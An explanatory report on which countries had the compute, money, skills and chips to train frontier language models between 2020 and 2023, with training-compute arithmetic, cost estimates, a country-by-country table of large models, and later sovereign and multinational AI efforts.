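# Which countries could build frontier AI in the early 2020s: the United States, China, Russia and the rest

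## What did it take to train a frontier AI model in the early 2020s?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that ranks among the most capable in the world when it is released. In the early 2020s (2020 to 2023), the best-known frontier models were large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can then write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. The period runs from GPT-3, which the San Francisco company OpenAI described in May 2020, to the end of 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. American companies built most of the leading models of those years. Developers in China, Russia and several other countries also trained language models, but a large model is not necessarily among the most capable.

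When people say that a country "has" advanced AI, they may mean one of three things. Its developers may be able to train a large language model from scratch. They may be able to train one that matches the best in the world that year, which takes far more resources. Or its people may only use a model that somebody else built, which can take little more than an internet connection and the owner's consent. A country can manage one of these and fall far short of another, mostly because the resources required differ so much.

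### What training is

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. These numbers start out random, so the output is random too. During training, software feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts each parameter to make that token more likely. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens.

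Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training. If the developer publishes the file, the model has open weights, and others can download, run and adapt it. If the developer keeps the file private, outsiders can still send text to the developer's computers and get replies, usually for a fee. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many readers there are, while printing costs grow with demand.

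GPT-3 made training large language models look worth paying for. Earlier systems typically had to be trained separately for each task on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 could attempt translation, three-digit arithmetic or question-answering after seeing a few examples in a user's prompt, with no change to its weights. It still trailed specialised systems on many tests, but performance improved fairly smoothly with model size, which gave other developers a reason to build bigger models.

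### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For language models of this type there is a simple estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction and roughly four more when the software works out the correction.

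GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, as Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). So its training compute was about

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10^23, and readers can check the formula against its other entries. Gopher, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, which gives 5.46 × 10^23. DeepMind's later Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters, 70 billion, but was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, which gives 5.63 × 10^23. It performed considerably better than Gopher with about the same compute.

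Companies and ministries sometimes announce a model by its parameter count alone, but training compute also depends on how much data the model was trained on. PanGu-α, a Chinese model from 2021, had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a sixth of GPT-3's.

### From operations to weeks

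An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, a type that engineers first designed for drawing images on screens. The A100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second at its peak. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so 40% of the peak is a fair working assumption. (EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, reached about 38% on its 20-billion-parameter model. Meta reached 47% on OPT-175B, its attempt to reproduce GPT-3.)

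At 40% of its peak, one A100 would need about eighty years to train GPT-3. It could not hold the model anyway: GPT-3's weights fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore split both the model and the work across a cluster, a large number of chips that a fast network joins into something like a single machine. Take a cluster of 1,024 A100s:

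1,024 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 1.28 × 10^17 operations a second

(3.15 × 10^23) ÷ (1.28 × 10^17) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

That is about four weeks. The estimate seems realistic, since Meta's training run on 992 A100s lasted about 33 days.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count or training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than sixty times GPT-3's total. On the same 1,024 chips, the run would take about five years. Nobody would start it, because the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. A developer would need 25,000 A100s to finish in about 75 days. The table gives comparable figures for other training runs, assuming each developer used A100s at 40% of their peak. PaLM is a Google model from 2022, and the last row is the largest training compute estimate Epoch AI has published.

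| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,024 A100s | Time on 25,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 4 weeks | 28 hours |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 7½ months | 9 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 5 years | 75 days |
| Largest published estimate | 5 × 10^26 | 124 years | 5 years |

A country whose best cluster held a thousand good chips could train its own GPT-3 in a month but had no practical way to train a GPT-4. A country's total number of chips can be misleading. Twenty-five thousand chips spread over fifty data centres could run finished models and support many smaller projects, but the training methods of the time depended on very fast links between chips, and ordinary connections between cities are much slower.

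A developer does not have to own the cluster it uses. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Developers can also rent computing power in a data centre in another country, which is usually called remote access. This gives a country with few chips a way to train frontier models, for as long as the foreign owner and the foreign government permit it.

### Electricity, text, people and money

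Most states that could obtain the chips could also have powered them, because training at this scale required only an ordinary industrial load. An A100 in a large server draws up to 400 watts, so 1,024 of them need about 0.4 megawatts and 25,000 need about 10 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling.

Text was not especially scarce either, at least in English. OpenAI's main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens, then added a second web collection, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. Cleaning the text took more work than finding it. Brown and colleagues, who built the most advanced language model of its day, admit that a bug in their filter left some test questions in the training data and that retraining the model was too expensive.

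Training a frontier model also took engineers who could split a model across a thousand chips, keep the chips busy and notice early when a run was going wrong. Few people had these skills in 2020, and a doctorate in machine learning did not necessarily teach them, because they came from practice on large clusters.

Google Cloud's list price for an A100 in 2022 was about $2.93 an hour. At that price, the four-week GPT-3 run would cost about $2 million and the 75-day GPT-4 run about $130 million. These figures leave out salaries, experiments and failed runs, and large customers pay less than list price, so they are mainly useful for comparing the two runs. A university consortium with a generous sponsor could afford $2 million, but it would take a very large company or a government to risk $130 million on a model that may not work.

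### What held other developers back

In 2022, Ben Cottier, then a research fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied how long other developers took to match GPT-3 and what slowed them down. His report, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, presents case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like" by his definition, meaning that they predict text, use all of their parameters for every token, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. The other two, PanGu-α and EleutherAI's model, fell short, but he included them because they looked like failed attempts to build a GPT-3-like model. The project took about 500 hours and drew on public documents, Cottier's own estimates, and consultations with about 30 experts, some 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

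His estimates for GPT-3 and for Meta's imitation of it two years later are below. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, so he thought there was a 10% chance that the true figure lay outside each range.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute cost including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
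| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final training run had become about seven times cheaper. Cottier attributes this largely to better chips, since an A100 could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI had used. Free software for training across many chips had also made the engineering easier.

Compute was the main obstacle in Cottier's cases, and expertise came second. Data and ideas mattered much less, because raw text was cheap and developers had published most of the methods. He estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries for an average project (with a wide interval, from 3 to 81 times) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text for GPT-3. The salary comparison is limited evidence because it measures what a team costs once somebody has hired it, which reveals little about a country where hardly anyone has done the work before. EleutherAI's attempt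 to reproduce GPT-3 is better evidence. The collective had free use of a cloud company's chips and still ran short. Its main engineer told Cottier that a lack of chips had held the group back more than a lack of skill. He was hardly a neutral judge of his own team's skill, but the group did finish a 20-billion-parameter model, and two people did most of the work.

Skill and money can partly replace each other, and Cottier wrote down a simple model of how:

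total compute budget = K × D × P ÷ U

Training a model costs roughly P × K × D / U. P is the cost of the final run at list price on chips running at peak speed, about $0.8 million for GPT-3 on A100s. K is the total compute for the project divided by the compute for the final run, so it rises with every experiment and failure. D is the share of the list price that the developer pays, and U is the share of peak speed that its chips achieve. A leading laboratory with its own chips might have K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, and would spend about $1 million. A newcomer renting chips might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, and would spend about $8.6 million on the same model. Allowing for the uncertainty in these estimates, Cottier concluded that $2 million would have been enough only for the top three to seven laboratories in the world, while $10 million would have been enough for about four people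 with a combined two years of relevant full-time experience.

At the scale of GPT-3, a country could make up for inexperience with a few million dollars. For GPT-4's compute, the same formula gives a cost of about $60 million for a skilled laboratory and about $550 million for a newcomer. This extrapolates well beyond the projects Cottier fitted the formula to. The newcomer would also need to find tens of thousands of chips, which were not always available even to buyers with enough money.

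Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3 when it appeared, but Cottier thinks they weren't yet convinced that scaling up language models would pay off so reliably. Once they were, DeepMind finished Gopher within seven months, and it was a better model than GPT-3. The fact that a country had no large model in 2021 is therefore only weak evidence that nobody there could have built one.

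Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many of the study's figures could be off by a factor of ten and that several conclusions rest on intuition. The sample is small and contains only language models. The study also compares organisations, so any conclusion about states requires further inference. Its headline estimate, that 23 months passed before anyone deliberately reproduced GPT-3, is shaky too. It counts OPT-175B as the successful reproduction because that model scored only about 2% worse on average across 14 tests, but Cottier later commented that he probably would not have classed it that way had he started the project afresh. I would be surprised if better data overturned the ranking of compute above raw text, given the size of the gap between them, but the ranking of compute above expertise is less secure.

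Using a finished model was far cheaper than building one. Cottier estimated that running one copy of BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, for a day cost about $240 and produced about 150 million English words. The largest deployment he thought viable would have cost about 20% as much in compute as developing such a model (his interval was 10% to 68%). He thought hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to run such a model independently.

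### Two thresholds and a moving frontier

This report uses two thresholds of training compute to compare countries. A GPT-3-class model is one trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP, and a GPT-4-class model is one trained with at least about 10^25, a hundred times as much. PaLM falls in between, with eight times the compute of GPT-3 and an eighth of GPT-4's.

Compute is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, because developers can waste it and methods improve. Cottier estimates that a developer who used fewer parameters and more text, as Chinchilla did, could match GPT-3 with a third of the compute, or almost exactly 10^23 FLOP. A model just above the lower threshold in 2023 could therefore be as good as GPT-3 or much worse, depending on how well it was made. But outsiders can often estimate compute from two published numbers, whereas test scores for Chinese, Russian and English models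 are hard to compare.

The frontier has moved past these fixed thresholds. A GPT-3-class model was at the frontier in 2020 but well behind it by the end of 2023. GPT-4's training compute has since been surpassed too, and Epoch AI's largest published estimate, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is 25 times higher. The 25,000 A100s that could train GPT-4 in 75 days would need about five years for a run of that size, roughly as long as 1,024 A100s would have needed to train GPT-4. Newer chips are much faster, but training costs have still risen, and *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* puts the cost of training today's leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

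## Which countries had trained a large model by the end of 2023?

By the end of 2023, developers in at least ten countries had trained a GPT-3-class language model, and Canada was probably an eleventh. The only known GPT-4-class models came from American companies, although a laboratory in London did part of the work on one of them. Several of the other countries relied on American companies for chips or money, so it is not always obvious which country a model belongs to.

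For each country, the table shows the largest model whose developer published enough to calculate its training compute. The exceptions are GPT-4, whose figure is Epoch AI's estimate, and Canada's Command, whose token count is private. All the other compute figures are 6 × parameters × training tokens. DeepMind's Gopher has its own row because more is public about its training than about Chinchilla's.

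| Country | Model and developer | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the chips stood | Owner of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-4, OpenAI | Mar 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 2 × 10^25 | Microsoft's cloud | American investors, chiefly Microsoft |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon-180B, Technology Innovation Institute | Sep 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | Amazon's cloud | Government of Abu Dhabi |
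| China | Qwen-72B, Alibaba | Nov 2023 | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | undisclosed | Alibaba |
| United Kingdom | Chinchilla, DeepMind | Mar 2022 | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | Google's data centres | Google |
| United Kingdom | Gopher, DeepMind | Dec 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | Google's data centre in Georgia, US | Google |
| France | BLOOM, BigScience | Jul 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | Jean Zay supercomputer, near Paris | None (a research collaboration) |
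| Israel | Jurassic-1, AI21 Labs | Aug 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | undisclosed | Private investors |
| Germany | Luminous Supreme, Aleph Alpha | 2022 | 70 billion | about 560 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | undisclosed | Private investors |
| Russia | YaLM-100B, Yandex | Jun 2022 | 100 billion | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | Yandex's own cluster | Yandex, through a Dutch parent company |
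| South Korea | HyperCLOVA, Naver | Sep 2021 | 82 billion | 300 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 | Naver's own cluster | Naver |
| Japan | PLaMo-13B, Preferred Networks | Sep 2023 | 13 billion | about 1.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | ABCI, a state supercomputer | Private investors |
| Canada | Command, Cohere | 2022–23 | about 52 billion | undisclosed | probably above 10^23 | Google's cloud | Private investors |

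Nearly all the parameter and token counts come from the developers, and no outsider audits them. The table may also understate what some countries had trained, because companies became more secretive as their models became products. Naver, for instance, announced a 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA in May 2021 but described only a smaller version in detail.

### The GPT-3 class

The lower threshold was not very demanding by 2023. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of a 10^23 FLOP training run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. It lists 81 models above that level from 18 countries, and another 86 that might have passed it. The count covers every kind of AI model, including DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and was published in April 2024, so some of the 18 countries may not have had a large language model by the end of 2023.

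DeepMind's Gopher was much more than an imitation of GPT-3. The laboratory trained it in November and December 2020 and kept it quiet for another year. The run took 920 hours, or 38 days, on 4,096 of Google's own AI chips, which Google calls TPUs. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, compared Gopher with earlier language models on 124 tasks, and it beat the best previous result on about 81% of them. At the time, then, a team in Britain had a frontier model. (The paper gives 300 billion training tokens, rather than the 325 billion in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. It also puts training compute at 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it counts calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.)

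Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, built HyperCLOVA because it wanted a model that worked well in Korean. Less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was Korean, measured in characters. Naver collected 562 billion tokens, almost half of them from blogs. An American developer could get most of its text from a public archive, but much of Naver's came from its own websites, which gave it an advantage over any foreign company that wanted to build a Korean model.

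HyperCLOVA reached the GPT-3 class only with longer training. In *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran most of their tests on a version trained on 150 billion tokens, using 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the GPT-3 class. The version that Naver offered to its own product teams was trained on 300 billion tokens, enough to reach that class. The shorter run lasted 13.4 days on a cluster of 1,024 A100s. If it used the whole cluster, the chips achieved about 20% of their peak speed, half of what a well-run project could expect. HyperCLOVA nearly matched a specialised model at classifying Korean film reviews (88.2% against 89.7%), but it was very poor at translating Korean into English, scoring 10.4 on a standard measure where a dedicated translation model scored 40.3. The researchers suspected that their training text contained too little English.

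The Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1 in August 2021, 15 months after OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had slightly more parameters than GPT-3 and used about the same training compute. AI21 Labs built it without the backing of a large technology company.

France had two efforts. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand volunteer researchers, trained BLOOM in 2022, using 384 A100s on the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer for nearly four months. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, released two small open-weight models before the end of that year. One of its founders, Arthur Mensch, co-wrote DeepMind's Gopher paper, so he brought some of the expertise that DeepMind had built up on Google's chips to a French company. Mistral's first model had about 7 billion parameters and would have needed about 2.3 trillion tokens of training text to reach the GPT-3 class. That is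 plausible but unconfirmed, because Mistral did not disclose how much text it used.

Germany's Aleph Alpha easily passed the lower threshold. Japan's Preferred Networks only just passed it, with a model less than a tenth of GPT-3's size that was trained on five times as much text. Cohere, in Toronto, very likely passed it with Command, which would have needed about 320 billion tokens of training text to do so. GPT-3 had used 300 billion, and developers were using more text every year.

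### Did anyone outside the United States reach the GPT-4 class?

Falcon-180B came closest. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, began training its Falcon models in December 2022 and finished in the first half of 2023. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023) reports that training Falcon-180B took 43,500 petaflop-days (days of computing at 10^15 operations a second), or 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the formula's result. This is twelve times GPT-3's total and more than PaLM's, but only 38% of the GPT-4-class threshold and about a fifth of what GPT-4 probably took.

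The institute did this without a supercomputer, by renting up to 4,096 A100s from Amazon. The links between servers carried a quarter as much data per chip as those in the best clusters, so its engineers had to write their own training software. They found that the chips still had to share one central part of the data centre's network. They also filtered the public web into 5 trillion tokens of English text, so they never had to show the model the same document twice. Apart from the funding, little of this depended on the institute being in Abu Dhabi.

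Falcon-180B seems to have been the best open-weight model at its release, but somewhat behind the frontier. Its developers called it one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. In their own tests it did slightly worse than PaLM-2 Large, and they compared it with GPT-4 on only a limited set of tasks because OpenAI had published so little. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), which dates the release to September 2023, makes a stronger claim than the developers did, describing Falcon-180B's results as comparable to GPT-4's.

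Epoch AI names three models from 2023 that reached 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2, which came from a Californian start-up. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough hardware, of which only ByteDance was from outside the United States. It checked other developers more briefly, and could have missed a company that kept its training compute secret, most plausibly in China. But a run at the threshold would have occupied about 12,400 A100s for 75 days at 40% of their peak. That is three times the cluster behind Falcon-180B, twelve times Naver's and more than thirty times what BLOOM used, so it is very unlikely that any of the smaller countries in the table trained such a model unnoticed.

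Google merged DeepMind with its Californian AI researchers, and the combined team built Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs, lists the model under the United States, the United Kingdom and "Multinational". If it counts as partly British, then Britain reached the GPT-4 class in 2023.

### Whose model is it?

A model can reasonably be assigned to a country by where its researchers worked, who owned its developer, or where the chips that trained it were located. All three methods place HyperCLOVA in South Korea, but they give conflicting answers for the models below.

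| Model | Where the researchers worked | Who owned the developer | Where the chips stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Mainly the United Kingdom | United States | United States |
| Falcon-180B | United Arab Emirates and France | United Arab Emirates | Amazon's cloud, country undisclosed |
| BLOOM | Dozens of countries | Nobody | France |

Published counts mostly assign models to countries by where the researchers are based. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the location of the authors' main organisation, which makes DeepMind's Gopher British. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, British developers had produced 41 large-scale models and the whole European Union 45. Counting DeepMind's models as American would make Britain's total much smaller.

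Gopher shows that people in London had the skills to build a frontier model, and they still had those skills after the training run ended. But Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, when it bought the company for about $500 million. Chatham House, a London think tank, presents the sale as an example of Britain's failure to keep a leading company it had raised. Google decided what DeepMind built and whether it published, and the chips were in the American state of Georgia. To build a similar model of its own in 2021, the British government would have needed a lab under different ownership and another computing cluster.

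Abu Dhabi's government owned the institute that trained Falcon-180B and chose to publish the weights, so no one else could prevent their release. But the institute depended on chips that belonged to Amazon, and Almazrouei and colleagues don't name a country when they describe the cluster. Amazon could have refused the business, or the US government could have ordered it to, and the institute had no comparable alternative. The workforce was also partly foreign, since several of the main engineers had listed LightOn, a Paris company, as their employer on an earlier paper about Falcon's training data.

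France supplied the supercomputer that trained BLOOM and a public grant of computing time, so no foreign cloud company could have stopped the run. The people who built the model came from more than 70 countries, and Hugging Face, a New York company with French founders, coordinated them. BLOOM shows that France had a machine capable of training a GPT-3-class model, but it is much weaker evidence that France alone had the team to do it.

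These tests don't cover who designed the chips. Naver, the French state and Abu Dhabi's institute all used Nvidia's A100, and DeepMind used Google's TPUs. South Korea ranks highest among the smaller countries because Naver owned its cluster, but Naver still had to buy the chips from an American company.

### What became of these efforts by 2026

Many more governments now pay for models of their own, though few are trying to match the frontier. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers AI projects that governments support with substantial public investment for national strategic reasons. It lists 185 up to June 2026, of which about 63 involve models. Developers are training 21 of these models from scratch below the frontier, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

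Most of the other model projects adapt open-weight models to a local language or to government work, which costs far less than training a new model. Of the 25 projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Mistral's models came next, ahead of Google's and Alibaba's, so the French company has become a supplier to other countries' national projects.

A smaller model can still be worthwhile for tasks that don't require a frontier model. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports that BgGPT, a government-funded Bulgarian model, did better on some Bulgarian school exams than well-known American models, especially those of similar size. It also reports that Swedish hospitals tested a national model for summarising medical records, partly because they would have complete control over it.

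South Korea shows how far a serious national effort still is from the frontier. A group led by SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 for a government programme, on about 10 trillion tokens. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for any one token, so its training compute was roughly

6 × (33 × 10^9) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

A.X K1 used 13 times as much training compute as HyperCLOVA, but that is a fifth of the compute needed to reach the GPT-4 class and about half of what Abu Dhabi used for Falcon-180B three years earlier. The largest published estimate for any model has since risen to about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. A.X K1 is surely better than HyperCLOVA or Falcon-180B because methods have improved so much, but South Korea has fallen further behind in compute.

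The United Arab Emirates has since moved hardware onto its own territory. CNAS lists a cluster of more than 4,000 recent Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi, which the government uses to keep sensitive data in the emirate but which an American company, Oracle, operates. In a dispute, Abu Dhabi would have physical possession of these chips, unlike those used for Falcon-180B, but it would still rely on Oracle to run them and on Nvidia to replace them. Across the index, over three-fifths of projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April 2026.

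### Could mid-sized countries build a frontier model together?

Several mid-sized countries might share a frontier model if none can afford its own. The fullest version of this proposal is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper argues that countries with considerable AI resources, but too few to stay at the frontier alone, should jointly fund a few large research sites. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff and receive rights to use the resulting models. The paper's main precedents are CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker.

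Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so ten countries could each pay a tenth and then run the model at home. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster for it will cost $20.6 billion. They extended past growth rates to make these projections, which they acknowledge are unreliable. They also cite a forecast by the head of the American company Anthropic that training runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026, whereas their own method gives $1.1 billion.

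Such a partnership could use Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 chips, each about three times as fast as an A100. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips could repeat GPT-4's training in under a month if nobody else used the machine. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, on the scale of today's largest published estimate of training compute, would take them about 20 months, which is too long. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and one of these could complete the larger run in about five months, even with chips no faster than Jupiter's. By then the leading companies will probably be training bigger models, and Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

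Their figures on talent are less convincing. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This includes anyone who was born elsewhere but has spent their whole career in California. The figure shows whom a joint project could try to recruit, but is little evidence of who would come. High salaries and the prospect of working for the public rather than for shareholders would help, but American companies can also raise salaries.

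Chatham House doubts that middle powers have the money. It puts the European Union's €20 billion for AI computing at about 5% of the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and points to Gaia-X, a troubled European attempt to build an alternative to American cloud services. It still favours regional partnerships and shared resources, but with more modest aims. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* says that only the United States and China can realistically bring together enough talent, data, energy and computing power. But the essay is mainly about Chinese industrial policy, and it states this as conventional wisdom without considering what a coalition could do.

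The disagreement is largely about whether a follower can make up for a smaller budget with better methods. Abecassis and colleagues point to Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the best models while spending less. But they describe both as still below the frontier, and each was a single company that could change direction in a week. A partnership of governments would have to agree on where to put the main site, who pays, and who may use the model for military purposes. For this reason, Abecassis and colleagues want independent managers who can act quickly, though they leave the details to the founding members.

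A partnership would not remove the dependence on American chips either. The proposal assumes that Nvidia and its competitors will keep selling to Europe, and acknowledges that reducing this dependence would require a separate investment in semiconductors.

Some cooperation exists on a smaller scale. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes work by the French national computing agency and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which computers in each country help train a shared model without the data leaving that country. It also mentions the Trillion Parameter Consortium, a group of supercomputing centres that develops very large models for science, although the group includes American centres too.

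BLOOM, a large model that researchers from dozens of countries trained together on a public supercomputer, is the closest precedent for such a partnership. It appeared two years after GPT-3 and used slightly more training compute. GPT-4, released the following year, used about fifty times as much as BLOOM. A new partnership would start with far more money and full-time staff. Abecassis and colleagues expect that even if it fell short, its members would be left with useful data centres, datasets and trained people. But they accept that only a model competitive with the frontier would free the members from relying on American or Chinese models.

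## Why was the United States ahead?

The United States was ahead because a few of its companies had everything needed to build a frontier model. Other countries had some of it. Britain had the researchers, Abu Dhabi had the money, and until late 2022 developers in China could buy the same Nvidia chips as American developers. But training a GPT-4-class model required more than ten thousand chips in one place, a business large enough to pay for them, and managers willing to risk about $100 million on the result. No company outside the United States is known to have had all of these by the end of 2023.

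### How large was the lead?

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly AI Index, which tracks notable AI models and private investment by country. The table's 2022 figures come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, and most of the later ones come from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2023 investment figures come from the *AI Index* summary for that year, which gives the American total and its ratio to China's, 8.7 to 1.

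| Year | Notable models, US | Notable models, China | Ratio | Private AI investment, US | Private AI investment, China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | 3 | 5.3 | $47.4 billion | $13.4 billion | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 61 | 15 | 4.1 | $67.2 billion | $7.7 billion | 8.7 |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | 11.7 |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23.0 |

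Britain came second in 2022 with eight models, and the European Union came second in 2023 with 21. By 2025, all of Europe had two models.

It's safer to compare countries within a year than to track one country over time, because Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand and keeps adding older ones to its database. The 2026 edition reports that releases fell in every major region in 2025, although the table appears to show an American rise from 40 to 50. The count also gives a minor model the same weight as GPT-4 and credits a model to every country where one of its authors works.

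Still, for three years running, American companies have raised more and more money relative to Chinese ones while their lead in notable models has shrunk. The gap in quality has shrunk too. By the measure in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The trends in money and models probably diverged partly because Chinese developers get more out of each dollar, and partly because private investment is a poor measure of what they spend.

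*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. It includes any system with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time the system started work. The United States hosted about 70% of the total computing performance in the dataset at the start of 2019 and about 75% in March 2025, while China's share went from about 20% to about 15%. China's share reached about 40% at the start of 2022, but the researchers aren't sure whether that rise was real or reflects gaps in their data. They estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so a single large machine can noticeably shift a country's share.

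They also put the American total at almost nine times China's, but their own figures give a ratio of about five in operations per second and about eight in "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. The second ratio is higher because H100-equivalents also count the faster, less precise arithmetic that newer chips can do.

### Chip design

Between 2019 and 2021, one Nvidia chip, the V100, supplied more than 90% of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. Nvidia has since lost share, but mostly to other American companies. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI chips amounted to 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of that total, Google's and Amazon's made up most of the rest, and those of China's Huawei made up a small but growing part. Of the 317 notable models since 2017 in Stanford HAI's chart, at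 least 263 used Nvidia or Google chips.

American dominance in chip design doesn't by itself explain much of the lead, because Nvidia sold to almost anyone who could pay. Google's TPUs were a partial exception, since other companies could rent them but not buy them. Chip design mattered more as a source of power over other countries, because a government that controls the best chips can decide who gets them.

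### Clusters

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 68% of the world's cloud computing market in 2019, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. They had the buildings, power contracts, networks and engineers for very large clusters before GPT-3 appeared. They also had paying customers for the chips between training runs, whereas a laboratory that bought ten thousand chips for one model would have had to find another use for them afterwards.

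Foreign developers could rent from the same companies, but the servers were not available in every country. The Oxford Internet Institute found that Amazon offered its P4d servers, which contain A100s, in only seven places: Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Seoul, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Dublin. Researchers in most countries had to send their data abroad to train a model.

Pilz and colleagues think cloud companies are the main reason for the American lead in computing power. Companies owned less than 40% of the computing performance in their dataset in 2019, when governments and universities owned about 60%. By 2025, companies owned about 80%. Britain, Germany and Japan had been strong in public supercomputing but had no cloud company of comparable size, so they fell behind as companies came to own more of the largest machines. The timing fits this explanation, though Pilz and colleagues don't test it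 against any other.

### The Oxford census

Cloud companies divide their services into regions, each a group of linked data centres, and tell customers which chips they can rent in each one. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) used this information in *AI Compute Sovereignty* to take a census of AI computing power. They checked the customer websites of nine providers, which together have about 70% of the world market, and recorded where each one offered AI chips.

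The type of chip determines what a region can be used for. The OECD's *AI compute*, which applies a similar method, classes the A100 as able to train a model, the cheaper A10 as able to adapt one, and the older T4 as able only to run one.

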